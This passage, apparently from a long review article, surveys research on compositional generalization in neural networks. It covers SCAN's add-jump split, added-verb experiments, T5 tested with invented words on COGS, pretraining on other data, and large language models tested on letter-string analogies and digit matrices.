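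The network easily extended "around right" from one verb to another. It therefore treated well-practised verbs as interchangeable, but it didn't do the same for directions. SCAN has four ordinary verbs but only two directions, and the training data in this split used "around" only with "left".

Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, tested a convolutional network, which processes a fixed window of neighbouring positions at a time, on the two hardest splits. It scored 69.2% on add-jump and 56.7% on around-right, far above the recurrent networks. Its errors were spread evenly across words. If it had learned some of the rules and missed others, the errors should have clustered around particular words, such as "thrice". The network carried out "jump left after walk" correctly but left out the jump in "jump left after run". A network can therefore score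 69% without learning anything like a rule for each word.

### SCAN in reverse

Bastings and colleagues raised a different objection, that a network can do well on parts of SCAN with a very simple method. It can move a pointer along the command and translate piece by piece, without keeping track of what it has already written. To show this, they removed the connections that feed each network's previous output back into it. The reduced networks still scored 100% on the random split. On the turn-left split, removing the connections raised accuracy from 81.1% to 92.0% for a simple recurrent network and from 59.1% to 90.8% for a GRU.

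They then reversed the task and called it NACS. The network reads the actions and writes a command that would produce them. For RUN WALK, both "run and walk" and "walk after run" are correct. A network that starts with "run" must continue with "and", while one that starts with "walk" must continue with "after", so it needs access to what it has already written. On the random split of NACS, the complete networks scored 99.8% and the reduced ones 61.1% and 51.2%. No network scored above 0.3% on the NACS version of add-jump.

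This is a good reason not to read too much into a high score on the easier splits, but it doesn't explain the low scores on add-jump, where the reduced networks got only 2.7% and 0.7%. Whether the simple method counts against a network is also debatable, since the method is close to variable binding and resembles the procedure Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues proposed for T5's copying.

### Adding more verbs

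In the add-jump split, a network can learn how verbs behave from only three ordinary ones: "walk", "run" and "look". Patel and colleagues added invented verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", each with its own action and the same grammar. They removed original examples to keep the training set no larger than before. "Jump" still appeared only once, by itself, and the test set was unchanged. With more verbs, the accuracy of both transformers and LSTMs rose until it was almost perfect. The result also held for several isolated verbs at once, and with 100 ordinary verbs in training, a transformer got 94.5% of longer commands right for ten verbs that it had seen only alone.

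The new verbs had to appear in enough commands. The networks did poorly in one experiment where a tenth of the new verbs had 500 longer commands each and most had just one. When the examples were spread evenly over many verbs, about 2,000 examples, less than a fifth of the original training set, were enough for a high score. Larger networks tended to do worse, although using more verbs reduced this problem.

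Patel and colleagues also measured how close the embedding of "jump" was to those of the other verbs after training. The more verbs the training set contained, the closer it was, by three different measures of distance. They suggest that the network applies the same operations to "jump" as to the other verbs because their vectors are similar. This evidence is only correlational, because they didn't move the embedding themselves and test whether accuracy changed. Similarity also can't be the whole explanation, because the network must treat "jump" like "walk" and still write JUMP, so some part of the vector has to remain distinctive.

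In *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023) added examples with new basic words to the training set. Their transformer scored 3.49% on add-jump with the original data, 77.37% with a training set twice as large and 99.68% with one 20 times as large. On around-right, its score rose from 19.86% to 73.02% and then 99.38%.

Accuracy was 96.09% with the largest variety of words and the around-right training set cut back to twice its original size, so most of the improvement came from variety rather than size. The gains were much smaller on GeoQuery, a set of questions written by people, where the best score rose from 42.37% to 47.85% on one split. GeoQuery poses other difficulties besides new words.

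Zhou and colleagues attribute the effect to the difficulty of memorising. A network can fit its training set by storing the answers or by learning the rules that generate them. Each new verb adds many more answers to store, but the rule for "twice" stays the same, so beyond some number of verbs, learning the rules becomes easier than memorising the answers. Repeating examples has the opposite effect because it makes them easier to memorise. When the researchers deliberately repeated examples during training on GeoQuery, accuracy on the same split fell from 42.37% to 24.84%.

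A more recent study, *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (Wold, Charpentier and Simon, 2025), measures variety more precisely. It used a version of SCAN with eight verbs, in which every command joins two phrases. One verb never appeared in one of the two positions during training, but always appeared there at test. The study varied how evenly the eight verbs were distributed in the other position and measured this by entropy, which is 0 bits if only one verb appears there and 3 bits if all eight appear equally often. Transformers, recurrent networks and convolutional networks all did better on the test as the entropy rose. Increasing the number of distinct examples from 3,000 to 6,000 made little difference to the transformer.

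The number of verbs and how evenly they were distributed had separate effects. At 2 bits, the transformer scored close to 100% when all eight verbs appeared, at unequal frequencies, but about 80% when only four appeared, at equal frequencies. All three types of network did poorly at 1 bit.

In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) built 120 variants of SCAN and trained 14 small transformers on each. With no added verbs, accuracy on "jump" was close to zero. In one series of variants, it was 3% with ten added verbs and 93% with 90. When the isolated word was "opposite" and the additions were invented modifiers, each with its own order of turns and actions, accuracy also rose with more additions, from near zero to between 60% and 90%.

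Not every kind of added variety helps. When Moisio and colleagues added 90 modifiers to the training set that already had 90 extra verbs, accuracy on "jump" fell from 93% to 76%. The training sets were all about the same size, so adding modifiers left fewer examples of each verb.

### Why three verbs leave the rule open

The original add-jump training set fits at least two hypotheses. One is that "twice" repeats the output of any verb. The other is that "twice" repeats the outputs of "walk", "run" and "look", while people use "jump" only by itself, as English speakers use "hello". The two hypotheses differ only on commands that are not in the training set, such as "jump twice".

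The data even favour the second hypothesis in one respect. Longer commands with "jump" make up 37% of SCAN. A random sample the size of the training set would contain nearly 4,900 of them, but the actual training set contains none. A learner that assumes its examples are typical has good reason to conclude that "jump" doesn't combine with other words.

Every other word that can form a command by itself also combines with "twice", "left" and the rest, which supports the first hypothesis. But the original data contain only three such words. With 90 more, the same pattern holds in 93 cases, which is a much better reason to expect it of "jump". Adding verbs makes the rule more plausible and a list of separate cases longer, but "jump" could still logically be an exception.

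Patel and colleagues first trained a transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, then trained it further on the original add-jump set. It generalised very poorly when all its weights could change in the second stage, but almost perfectly from the same examples when only the embeddings and the output layer could change. With the rest of the network fixed, the easiest way to fit "jump" was apparently to give it an embedding that the network could already process as a verb.

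Researchers disagree about whether tests like these are fair. According to Moisio and colleagues, a 2019 definition of a fair test by Geiger and others allows a new word where similar words have appeared, but not a new type of phrase. Moisio and colleagues find this too strict, because people readily understand sentences with structures they have never seen. The definition also doesn't resolve the main difficulty with add-jump. It may be fair to test "jump" where "walk" has appeared if the two are the same kind of word, but the network has to guess that they are.

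### When a network is certain to solve the jump task

A network can answer every training example correctly without following the task's rules. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) proves that two conditions, together with correct training answers, guarantee a solution that follows them. The network's steps must match the steps of the task, and its internal values must distinguish exactly what the task requires.

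Li applies the theorem to an existing network for the jump task. The network gives each word two embeddings. The first, for syntax, helps determine which words in the command the network attends to, and the second, for meaning, determines what it outputs for those words. During training, the method adds random noise to both embeddings and penalises large values, which pushes the network to drop any distinction the task doesn't require.

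Li proves that if the network gets every training command right and both embeddings carry as little information as possible, all four ordinary verbs must have the same syntax embedding. Given "jump twice", the network therefore reads the first word two times, as it would for "walk twice". The meaning embedding there gives JUMP, so the output is JUMP JUMP. Minimizing information rules out the exception hypothesis, which requires the network to store a difference between "jump" and "walk" that no training answer depends on.

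Part of the proof is a computer search through all the alternative syntax embeddings. The simplest one differs from a linguist's grammar because it also puts "left", "right" and "around" in the same class as the verbs. The network can still use the pattern of the other words to tell the commands apart.

Li's guarantee assumes that the network looks at exactly one position for each action, and that commands with the same syntax have outputs of the same length. It also depends on the most economical embeddings, which training might fail to reach. Li points out that a network without the guarantee, such as an ordinary transformer, may still find the right solution, and this happens when the training set has enough verbs.

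Other systems succeed because their designers built part of the solution into them. Wold and colleagues included a network that treats all verbs as interchangeable by design, and it solved their task even at 0 bits. MIRAGE, the system in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), scored 99.59% on SCAN after training only on randomly generated grammars, but it received a specification of SCAN's grammar. These results show that the task is solvable but give little evidence about whether a network can discover the rules from examples.

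Adjusting the training procedure has not been enough so far. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, studied weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero and favours simpler solutions. In one task, small transformers had to combine two known operations in new pairs. Their accuracy on the new pairs was 0.93 when weight decay was applied during a well-chosen quarter of training, but 0.15, no better than chance, when it was applied only at the start. But on the original add-jump split, two-layer transformers failed under every schedule that Ali tried.

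### A missing bias or a weak one

Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks of the time could not extract systematic rules from their training data. Patel and colleagues concluded that SCAN makes ordinary networks look worse than they are. They think these networks do have an inductive bias towards the rule, meaning they tend to learn it rather than other solutions that fit the data equally well. But they think this bias is weaker than in specialised networks.

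The experiments with added verbs support the second view on whether the bias exists. The test commands stayed the same and "jump" still appeared only on its own in training, so a network with no preference for the rule could just as well have treated "jump" as an exception. The 1.2% accuracy from 2018 therefore doesn't show that recurrent networks, let alone transformers, can't learn rules that cover a role-shifted verb.

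Lake and Baroni have the better case on the strength of the bias. Ten additional verbs had almost no effect in the 2026 experiments, and a network needs dozens before it reliably treats "jump" like the other verbs. People seem to need far fewer. Patel and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people generalised from only 14 training examples in a similar task with nonsense words.

The comparison with people isn't quite even, because an adult who meets "dax" or "zup" already knows thousands of words and how they combine, while a network trained from scratch on SCAN starts with no experience of language. Pretraining on a large body of text provides some of that experience, and Zhou and colleagues note that pretrained models do substantially better on tests of this kind.

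## Pretrained models and words they have never met

Pretrained models usually do much better than untrained ones when a familiar word appears in a new role, but part of this advantage comes from earlier exposure to the word. T5's pretraining data, for instance, contains "jump" in many ordinary sentences. The advantage shrinks, and sometimes reverses, when researchers substitute words that are absent from the pretraining data.

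### T5 on SCAN

Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, fine-tuned T5-small, which has 60 million weights, on SCAN and compared it with the same architecture trained from random weights. They then tested pretrained versions of T5 with up to 11 billion weights.

| Missing from training | T5-small, no pretraining | T5-small, pretrained | T5-11B, pretrained |
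|---|---|---|---|
| Longer commands with "jump" (add-jump) | 1.4% | 84.1% | 98.3% |
| Longer commands with "turn left" | 45.7% | 73.0% | 87.9% |
| Plain "right" with every verb | 44.6% | 88.7% | 91.1% |
| "Opposite right" with every verb | 30.5% | 58.2% | 99.1% |
| "Around right" with every verb | 5.3% | 31.8% | 49.2% |
| Outputs of 24 or more actions (length) | 19.4% | 10.9% | 2.0% |

Scores improved the most on the add-jump split. T5-base, the version that Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues used for the vocabulary flip, scored 99.5% on it, about as well as systems designed for SCAN. On the length split, however, pretraining lowered T5-small's score, and the largest model did worst.

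Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly helps a model substitute similar words for one another, because it places their vectors close together. This would explain why the gains were smaller when the missing item was a phrase such as "around right". Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues warned that this kind of similarity could be mistaken for an abstract rule.

Pretraining doesn't guarantee success even on add-jump. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, fine-tuned T5 and BART, another pretrained sequence-to-sequence transformer. T5 scored 95.0% on add-jump, while BART scored 0.4%, no better than an untrained network. But BART scored 67.6% on the same split of NACS, the reversed version of SCAN, so its failure may come more from SCAN's format than from a general weakness in BART.

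### Pretraining on other languages, code and proteins

If the benefit comes from knowing which English words are alike, a model that has read little or no English shouldn't get it. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, tested this on SCAN and on COGS, a benchmark in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. Some words appear in only one grammatical role in COGS's training sentences and in a different role in the test. For example, "hedgehog" appears only in the subject in training but in the object in the test.

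The models in the table all have roughly the architecture of T5-base. The SCAN average covers seven splits.

| Pretraining data | Add-jump | SCAN average | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 43.3% | 32.3% |
| Mainly English text | 93.6% | 65.2% | 83.3% |
| 101 languages, under 5% English | 9.7% | 56.1% | 83.4% |
| Mainly program code | 5.2% | 66.4% | 82.6% |
| Protein sequences | 0.0% | 32.5% | 16.1% |

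Orhan also fine-tuned a smaller model pretrained only to translate German into French. It averaged 70.6% on SCAN, compared with 59.4% for the same network without pretraining, and scored 83.4% on COGS, compared with 62.7%. Orhan concludes that overlap in language isn't necessary for pretraining to help and that the similar-words explanation is doubtful.

The averages support Orhan, but the add-jump scores are less clear. Models trained mostly on code or on other languages stayed below 10% on add-jump, which suggests that much of T5's gain there depends on English. A larger multilingual model, with about 3 billion weights, reached only 40.0%. The exception is the German-to-French model, which rose from 2.9% to 62.7% without any English in its training. Pretraining probably brings at least two benefits, one from learning particular words and another that carries over between languages and even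 from code.

Pretraining on proteins mostly lowered scores. A protein model with about 3 billion weights got nothing right on COGS, while the same network without pretraining got 15.5%. On SCAN, however, the larger protein model did better than its counterpart without pretraining. Unlike the other pretrained models, the protein models had no embeddings for English text, so Orhan gave them T5's tokenizer and had them learn every embedding during fine-tuning. The low scores could come from the new embeddings as much as from the protein pretraining.

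All the successful models scored about 83% on COGS because 18 of its 21 kinds of test put a known word in a new role, while three require new sentence structures, such as deeper nesting. A model that solved all 18 and none of the three would score about 86%. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites earlier models that fit this pattern, scoring near 90% on new roles and near 0% on new structures. With a simpler output format, similar models got about 10% of the new structures right.

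Researchers disagree about why the gap is so wide. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, argue that irrelevant details of COGS's formulas affect the scores. Spacing alone can affect them, since Sun and colleagues report that T5 would have scored zero on COGS if they had counted misplaced spaces as errors. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, attribute the difference between an easy COGS task and a hard one to deep properties of the tasks themselves.

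### Replacing words that T5 already knows

In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed that children can form the plural of "wug", a word she had invented. The result would have meant little with "slug", because a child could have remembered hearing "slugs". Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) argue in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* that SCAN and COGS have the same problem when the model is pretrained, because it may have already seen the test words used in the tested way. T5, for example, has almost certainly read sentences in which somebody sees a hedgehog, so "hedgehog" appears in a new role only relative to the fine-tuning data.

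They replaced these words in both the sentences and the formulas of COGS, then fine-tuned T5-base on the result. One method used invented strings such as "bahufowu" and "dvalcxw". A search confirmed that none of these strings occurred in T5's pretraining text, though T5 had been trained on the tokens that make them up.

The other method added 21 new tokens to the vocabulary, one for each word, so each word had a single embedding that pretraining had never adjusted. Kim and colleagues tried three starting points for these embeddings: random numbers, the average of T5's existing embeddings plus some noise, and embeddings that T5 had never used.

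In every experiment, fine-tuning continued until T5 got all the training sentences with the new words right. Kim and colleagues also wrote test sentences that kept each word in its training role. After training on "The bahufowu ate the cake", for instance, T5 had to translate "The bahufowu ate the donut". These sentences measure how hard the new word itself is to handle, apart from any change in its role.

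| Words used | COGS overall | Word in a new role | Word in its training role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English words | 83.3% | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| Invented strings (four sets) | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New embeddings, random start | 32.3% | 36.8% | 79.3% |
| New embeddings, average start | 6.0% | 7.0% | 37.9% |
| New embeddings, leftover start | 5.9% | 6.8% | 40.4% |

The length of the invented strings and their resemblance to English made little difference. Kim and colleagues estimate that earlier work overestimated T5's ability by 14 to 19 percentage points based on the results with invented strings, and by about 51 points based on the best result with new embeddings.

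They then tested whether pretraining caused the low scores. With new embeddings, T5-small scored 74.9% without pretraining and 27.9% after pretraining on the full trillion tokens. They also pretrained their own versions on less text. Scores fell from 67.8% with one million tokens to 51.6% with 50 million, but rose to 78.7% with 100 million and were 72.2% with a billion.

Kim and colleagues call this inverse scaling, meaning that performance gets worse with more data. The overall correlation is weak (−0.29, p = 0.07), and the full T5-small was trained on web pages instead of Wikipedia. The evidence is much stronger for a large difference between the fully pretrained model and the untrained one than for a steady decline in between.

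Kim and colleagues argue that controlling which words appear in fine-tuning is not enough, even though pretraining never included the COGS task. With only that control, they say, the test measures whether a model can adapt to a task in which certain words change roles. COGS was meant to test whether a learner that understands "X saw Y" also understands "Y saw X" without having met that second combination. This is Fodor and Pylyshyn's original question, and a model that has already read both sentences can't help to answer it.

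### The same substitutions in untrained networks

Sun and colleagues extended the experiment with invented strings to SCAN's turn-left split and to GeoQuery, and also tested networks with no pretraining. Some of the strings alternated consonants and vowels, and others were random letters.

| Test | Model | Original words | Alternating strings | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | T5 | 82.9% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
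| | BART | 78.6% | 44.5% | 33.5% |
| | Transformer, no pretraining | 56.1% | 57.6% | 56.6% |
| SCAN, turn left | T5 | 70.3% | 20.0% | 17.7% |
| | BART | 63.1% | 37.7% | 23.9% |
| | Transformer, no pretraining | 64.8% | 60.4% | 61.9% |
| GeoQuery, new combinations | T5 | 54.1% | 43.3% | 43.1% |
| | BART | 48.2% | 40.8% | 41.4% |
| | Transformer, no pretraining | 37.9% | 37.5% | 37.6% |

The pretrained models' scores fell on all three tests, while the untrained transformer's barely changed. On COGS and turn-left, the untrained transformer ended up scoring higher than they did. SCAN scores vary between training runs, by 10 points or more in several cases, but T5's drop of about 50 points is far too large for that variation to explain.

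The steady scores of the transformer trained from scratch aren't surprising. Such a network typically reads each word as one token with a random initial embedding, so "bahufowu" starts out no different from "hedgehog". Its scores confirm that the new strings left the underlying problem unchanged, but they can't show why T5 did worse, because T5 also has to read and write each invented word piece by piece. On a random split of GeoQuery, which doesn't hold back any particular combinations, T5 still fell from 92.5% to about 89%, so unfamiliar strings by themselves lower its accuracy somewhat.

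### A missing rule or a poor embedding?

Kim and colleagues argue that a fully systematic learner, once it had learned the training sentence with a new word, could use that word in any role, however the word was represented. T5's accuracy ranged from 6% to 83% depending on the representation, so they conclude that it lacks this robust kind of systematicity.

Their own control sentences suggest a more limited conclusion for the invented strings. In all four sets, T5 did at least as well with the word in a new role as in its training role. T5 had trouble with the word itself wherever it appeared, and moving it from subject to object added no errors. The drop from 83% is therefore not evidence that T5 was missing the rule.

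With new embeddings that started from random values, however, T5 translated 79.3% of sentences correctly when the word was in its training role and only 36.8% when it was in a new one. Kim and colleagues point out that unfamiliarity can't account for that gap. T5 could also write the new tokens, since about 97% of its answers for words in new roles contained at least one.

The architecture isn't the obstacle either. The gap between the two kinds of sentence was less than three points in T5-small without pretraining, four points after pretraining on a billion tokens, and 48 points in the fully pretrained model.

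This is probably because pretraining fits the rest of the network to a particular arrangement of embeddings. Each new token appears in just one training sentence, so its vector only has to change enough for T5 to get that sentence right, and doesn't have to move near the vectors of other nouns. In an untrained network, by contrast, the embeddings start out random, and the network learns them together with its rules.

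This fits Patel and colleagues' finding on SCAN that a trained transformer learned to use "jump" like other verbs when only its embeddings and output layer could change. If the same experiment with T5 raised accuracy sharply, the frozen part of the network must already have contained the rule. The original failure must then have come from where the new word's vector ended up in the embedding space.

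The three starting points fit this account. Averaging the existing embeddings gives all 21 new tokens nearly identical vectors, and tokens that never occur in pretraining tend to end up with nearly identical vectors too. T5 may have confused these tokens with one another, which would explain why it did badly even with words in their training roles. Random vectors are easier to tell apart. New embeddings may also partly explain why Orhan's protein models did so poorly.

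T5 can move "bahufowu" from subject to object without loss, so it has evidently learned something more general than a list of words and the roles it has seen them in. But what it has learned works only on familiar kinds of vectors, so it falls short of Marcus's standard for an operation on variables.

Which test matters more depends on the question. The invented strings give the closer comparison with people, because psychologists test people with made-up words such as "gorp" and "pilk", which are made of familiar sounds. Kim and colleagues say it is unclear what the human equivalent of a new embedding would be.

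### The same grammar with different words

A model could also show that it has learned a structure by using it to learn a second task with other words. In *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, An, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether T5-base and GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, could do this. In the paper's example, a model learns to turn "ab" into "AB". Learning to translate the two items in order should help it with other letters, but memorising the pair would not.

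In the main experiment, a model first learned to translate sentences into formulas in an artificial language. It then trained on a version of COGS that An and colleagues had adapted so that its sentences and formulas shared the artificial language's grammar but none of its words. The tests came from the structural part of COGS, where models normally fail. One test nested clauses up to 12 deep, while the COGS training sentences went no deeper than two. The model could practise deep nesting in the artificial language, but only with different words.

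As a control, other copies of each model started with a structurally different task. This task used the same words and input sentences as the artificial language, but its formulas reversed the order of the parts in each grammatical rule. An and colleagues also repeated every experiment with randomly initialised models.

| Model | COGS only | Same grammar first | Different grammar first |
|---|---|---|---|
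| T5 | 18.7% | 71.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-2 | 8.0% | 47.9% | 8.1% |
| T5, no pretraining | 4.7% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| GPT-2, no pretraining | 5.1% | 6.8% | 4.7% |

Practice with the same grammar raised T5's accuracy by 53 points and GPT-2's by 40, but the control task, practice with a different grammar, didn't help either model. Since the control task used the same words and input sentences, general practice at turning sentences into formulas can't explain the gains.

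The reversed grammar may have taught the models patterns that they then had to unlearn, which would make it a harsh control. But An and colleagues also tried partly different grammars, including one that reversed the order inside each clause and left the way clauses combine unchanged. T5 still did better after learning that grammar than with COGS alone, so a partial match is enough for some of the structure to carry over.

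T5 took longer to learn the part that transferred. It reached 90% of its final accuracy on the artificial language about 48,000 training steps before the benefit for COGS reached 90% of its final size. A model that has mastered a task with its training words may therefore not yet have learned a version of the rule that works with other words.

Much of what transferred seems to be in a small part of the network. T5-base has 432 attention heads, each of which computes its own attention pattern. Removing one head usually had little effect specific to the test sentences, but for about a dozen heads the effect was large. When An and colleagues froze the 36 most important heads so that the COGS training couldn't overwrite them, accuracy on deep nesting rose from 92.8% to 96.6%. Freezing 36 random heads gave 92.9%.

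These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues. An and colleagues took their replacement words from an English word list, so T5 already had good embeddings for them, and it saw the second set of words in thousands of training sentences before the test. T5 can transfer a grammar from some familiar words to others and still fail, as it did, on a single new vector seen in only one sentence.

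The models without pretraining are harder to compare. T5-small got 75% on COGS in one study and T5-base got 6.7% in the other, but most of the first score comes from words in new roles, while the second comes entirely from new structures. An and colleagues also trained every model with the very small weight changes that suit fine-tuning, which may have held back the models that started from scratch. But those models reached more than 98% on the artificial language, so they had learned that task and still couldn't transfer it.

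### What a model has to read to gain these skills

Madasu and Srivastava (2022), in *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?*, tested whether pretraining helps with 19 classification tasks that have little to do with language. Several resemble the tasks from the vocabulary flip, including palindrome and repetition detection. Pretrained models generally did better and needed fewer examples. Without pretraining, the networks completely failed to learn palindromes and anagrams, even from 10,000 examples. Smaller networks without pretraining did somewhat better than large ones, but still much worse than the pretrained models.

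To find out what the models had gained from text, Madasu and Srivastava varied the pretraining data and compared average accuracy on six of the tasks. After 10,000 task examples, BERT scored 64% without pretraining and 91% with pretraining on short English sentences. Shuffling the words within each sentence before pretraining lowered the score only slightly, to 89%. Pretraining on program code gave the highest score, 97%. Even English words drawn at random, with common words more frequent than rare ones, apparently raised the score to 94%. The advantage disappeared only when the "words" were arbitrary three-letter combinations, which left BERT at 64%.

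The figure for random words may be a copying error, because the paper reports exactly the same averages for random words, Chinese text and multilingual text at all fifteen training set sizes. DeBERTa, a similar model, gained less from the random words, going from 78% to 87%.

Madasu and Srivastava say the three-letter combinations failed because they lack word structure, such as shared stems and endings, but they didn't test this separately. They also can't rule out that pretraining simply makes a network easier to train. They used the same symbols in training and test, so we can't tell from a high score on palindromes whether the model would recognise one made of new letters. T5 did that in the zero-shot setting, and these experiments suggest that at least part of its ability came from pretraining.

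A more direct approach is to design the pretraining so that no symbol has a fixed role. *SIP* (Lindemann, Koller and Titov, 2023) pretrained a transformer to imitate finite-state transducers, simple machines that rewrite a string by reading one symbol at a time, moving between a few internal states and writing output as they go. For example, a transducer that deletes the zeros at the start of a number and copies everything after them needs two states, because it has to delete a zero at the start but copy one that comes later.

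Lindemann and colleagues generated 40,000 random machines, each with two to four states and its own set of 5 to 25 symbols, picked at random from keyboard characters and phonetic letters. The transformer received a list of all of a machine's transitions and an input string, and had to produce the machine's output. With only five examples per machine, and with the same symbol doing different things in thousands of machines, it couldn't get far by memorising what each symbol usually does. It had to look up the symbol's role in the list, which is close to variable binding.

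A new task, such as shortening "Jane Doe" to "J. Doe", comes without a description. Lindemann and colleagues replaced the description with a series of adjustable vectors, which started as the average of several machines' descriptions, and fine-tuned them with the rest of the network on examples of the task. The model learned such tasks from few examples and generalised better beyond its training data, including to machines more complex than any in its pretraining. It also converted spelling to pronunciation well. The researchers found from its internal activations that it tracked the state the underlying machine would be in, although no one had trained it to do so.

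The design trains the transformer to assign new roles to symbols, but this training includes every symbol in its vocabulary. A character from outside the vocabulary would still have an embedding that the network had never learned to use.

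## Large language models given a rule in the prompt

Lindemann and colleagues had to pretrain a transformer specifically to read the description of a rule and apply it. Large language models can do something similar without that training, using a rule or a few examples in the prompt. In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that these models often failed when the symbols were unfamiliar or in an unusual order. Newer models do much better. In one set of planning problems, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 with the original names and 231 when random strings replaced them.

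### Why the results are hard to interpret

Anyone with access to a chatbot can run this kind of test without training a model or seeing its weights. But most companies don't publish their training data, so an outsider can't tell whether a problem is new to the model. The symbols are rarely strictly new either, since even a made-up word consists of familiar tokens. Most prompt tests therefore put familiar tokens in unfamiliar roles.

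Linguistics olympiad puzzles give some sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar and translate more. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason in writing before it answers, solved 19 puzzles from one collection perfectly. But *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) notes that these were mainly in well-documented languages such as Italian, Japanese and Turkish, which o1 may already have learned in training. The model scored zero on a puzzle in Maonan, a minority language of southern China.

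*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tests models on counterfactual tasks, which change the conditions of a familiar task but keep the procedure the same. A model with a general procedure should do about as well on both versions. GPT-4 and three other models scored above chance on most of the changed tasks but worse than on the originals, which suggests that they relied partly on methods that only fit the usual conditions. A drop in score is still ambiguous, because changing the symbols often changes the task in other ways. The new version may require counting, break into more tokens or have a less predictable answer.

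### Losing the place in a long string

Some well-known failures did not involve new symbols. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested copying, reversal and addition in *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*. They prompted GPT-3 with four examples and fine-tuned T5 on 2,000 numbers of up to five digits. For copying, they put spaces between the digits so that each digit was a single token, which rules out token splitting as an explanation.

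GPT-3 could copy random numbers of up to 80 digits, but it did poorly beyond about 30 digits when the digits repeated. T5 got only 78% of five-digit repeating numbers right, although it had trained on numbers of that length. Reversal was harder. GPT-3 did poorly on lists of more than about 20 common nouns, and the fine-tuned models tended to return only part of a long list.

Qian and colleagues suspect that transformers copy by pattern matching, finding the place in the input that matches what they have just written and writing whatever comes next. In 3 9 4 1, the digit 9 occurs once, so the digit after it has to be 4. In 2 2 2 2 2, every position looks the same, so the model can easily continue from the wrong one.

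Their remedies support this explanation. When they put a different letter before each digit, as in A 2 B 2 C 2, T5 copied all numbers of up to five digits correctly and did better on longer ones. They also had GPT-3 and T5 write out a series of actions, such as moving a cursor one place to the right or copying the digit under it. With 15 examples of up to five digits, both models copied repeating numbers of up to 80 digits without error. The cursor marks the position, much like the memory address in Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues' account of how T5 copies letters.

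The test used the same digits as the examples, so these failures are evidence about length and repetition. They don't show that GPT-3 lacked a rule that carries over to other symbols.

### Letter-string analogies

If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people answer *ijkm*, replacing the last letter with its successor. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 university students on most types of these problems. They concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

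However, GPT-3's training data contained the ordinary alphabet many times. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, gave it problems based on a randomly ordered alphabet, some of which also required skipping a letter, and it did much worse than people on nearly all of them. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more systematically by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new positions, or by replacing the letters with a list of other symbols. They printed the new alphabet in the prompt.

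On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models' accuracy fell as the alphabet became less familiar, and it fell most with the symbols. On harder problems, such as those where the second string runs backwards, people did badly too, and the gap between people and the models was smaller.

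*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024), a reply, accepted that scores fell but argued that this was because a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet, and language models count badly. When GPT-4 was able to write and run code, it used code to look up the positions without being told to. It got 70 of 120 problems right, which was not significantly different from people's accuracy. Of its 50 errors, 23 followed a valid but less abstract rule, such as swapping the second and fourth letters when the intended rule was to sort all the letters.

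They also checked whether GPT-4 could have seen the problems before, since Hodel and West had published theirs. GPT-4 with code did almost as well on a newly scrambled alphabet. Without code, an older version whose training data ended before Hodel and West published did about as badly as the newer one.

It is hard to credit the code alone for the improvement, because Webb and colleagues told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, while the version with code could reason at length first. That written reasoning might have helped even if GPT-4 had never run a program.

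Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation, because a solver only needs to know which letter comes next, not that *b* is the sixth letter. They had also asked the models for the next letter in each new alphabet, and GPT-4 was right every time. Its difficulty was therefore probably in finding several successors and combining them in a single immediate answer, rather than in understanding the new order.

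Lewis and Mitchell's results on a second task, digit matrices, suggest that new symbols weren't the main obstacle. A digit matrix is a three-by-three grid of digits that follow a pattern, with one cell left empty. In one version, Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits with symbols, and in another they moved the empty cell from its usual place at the end.

| Solver | Digits | Symbols | Digits, empty cell moved |
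|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 79.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

Replacing every digit lowered the models' scores by about two points, while moving the empty cell lowered them by more than 30. A model can fill an empty cell at the end by continuing the text, as it was trained to do in pretraining, but it can't fill one in the middle that way.

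The symbol version left out patterns in which the digits count up or down, because the symbols had no order. The remaining patterns depend only on which cells contain the same thing. Most of the letter-string rules, by contrast, used an order that the model had just read in the prompt. The GPT models of that time could therefore recognise when arbitrary symbols were the same, but had trouble using a new relation between them.

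### Probable and improbable answers

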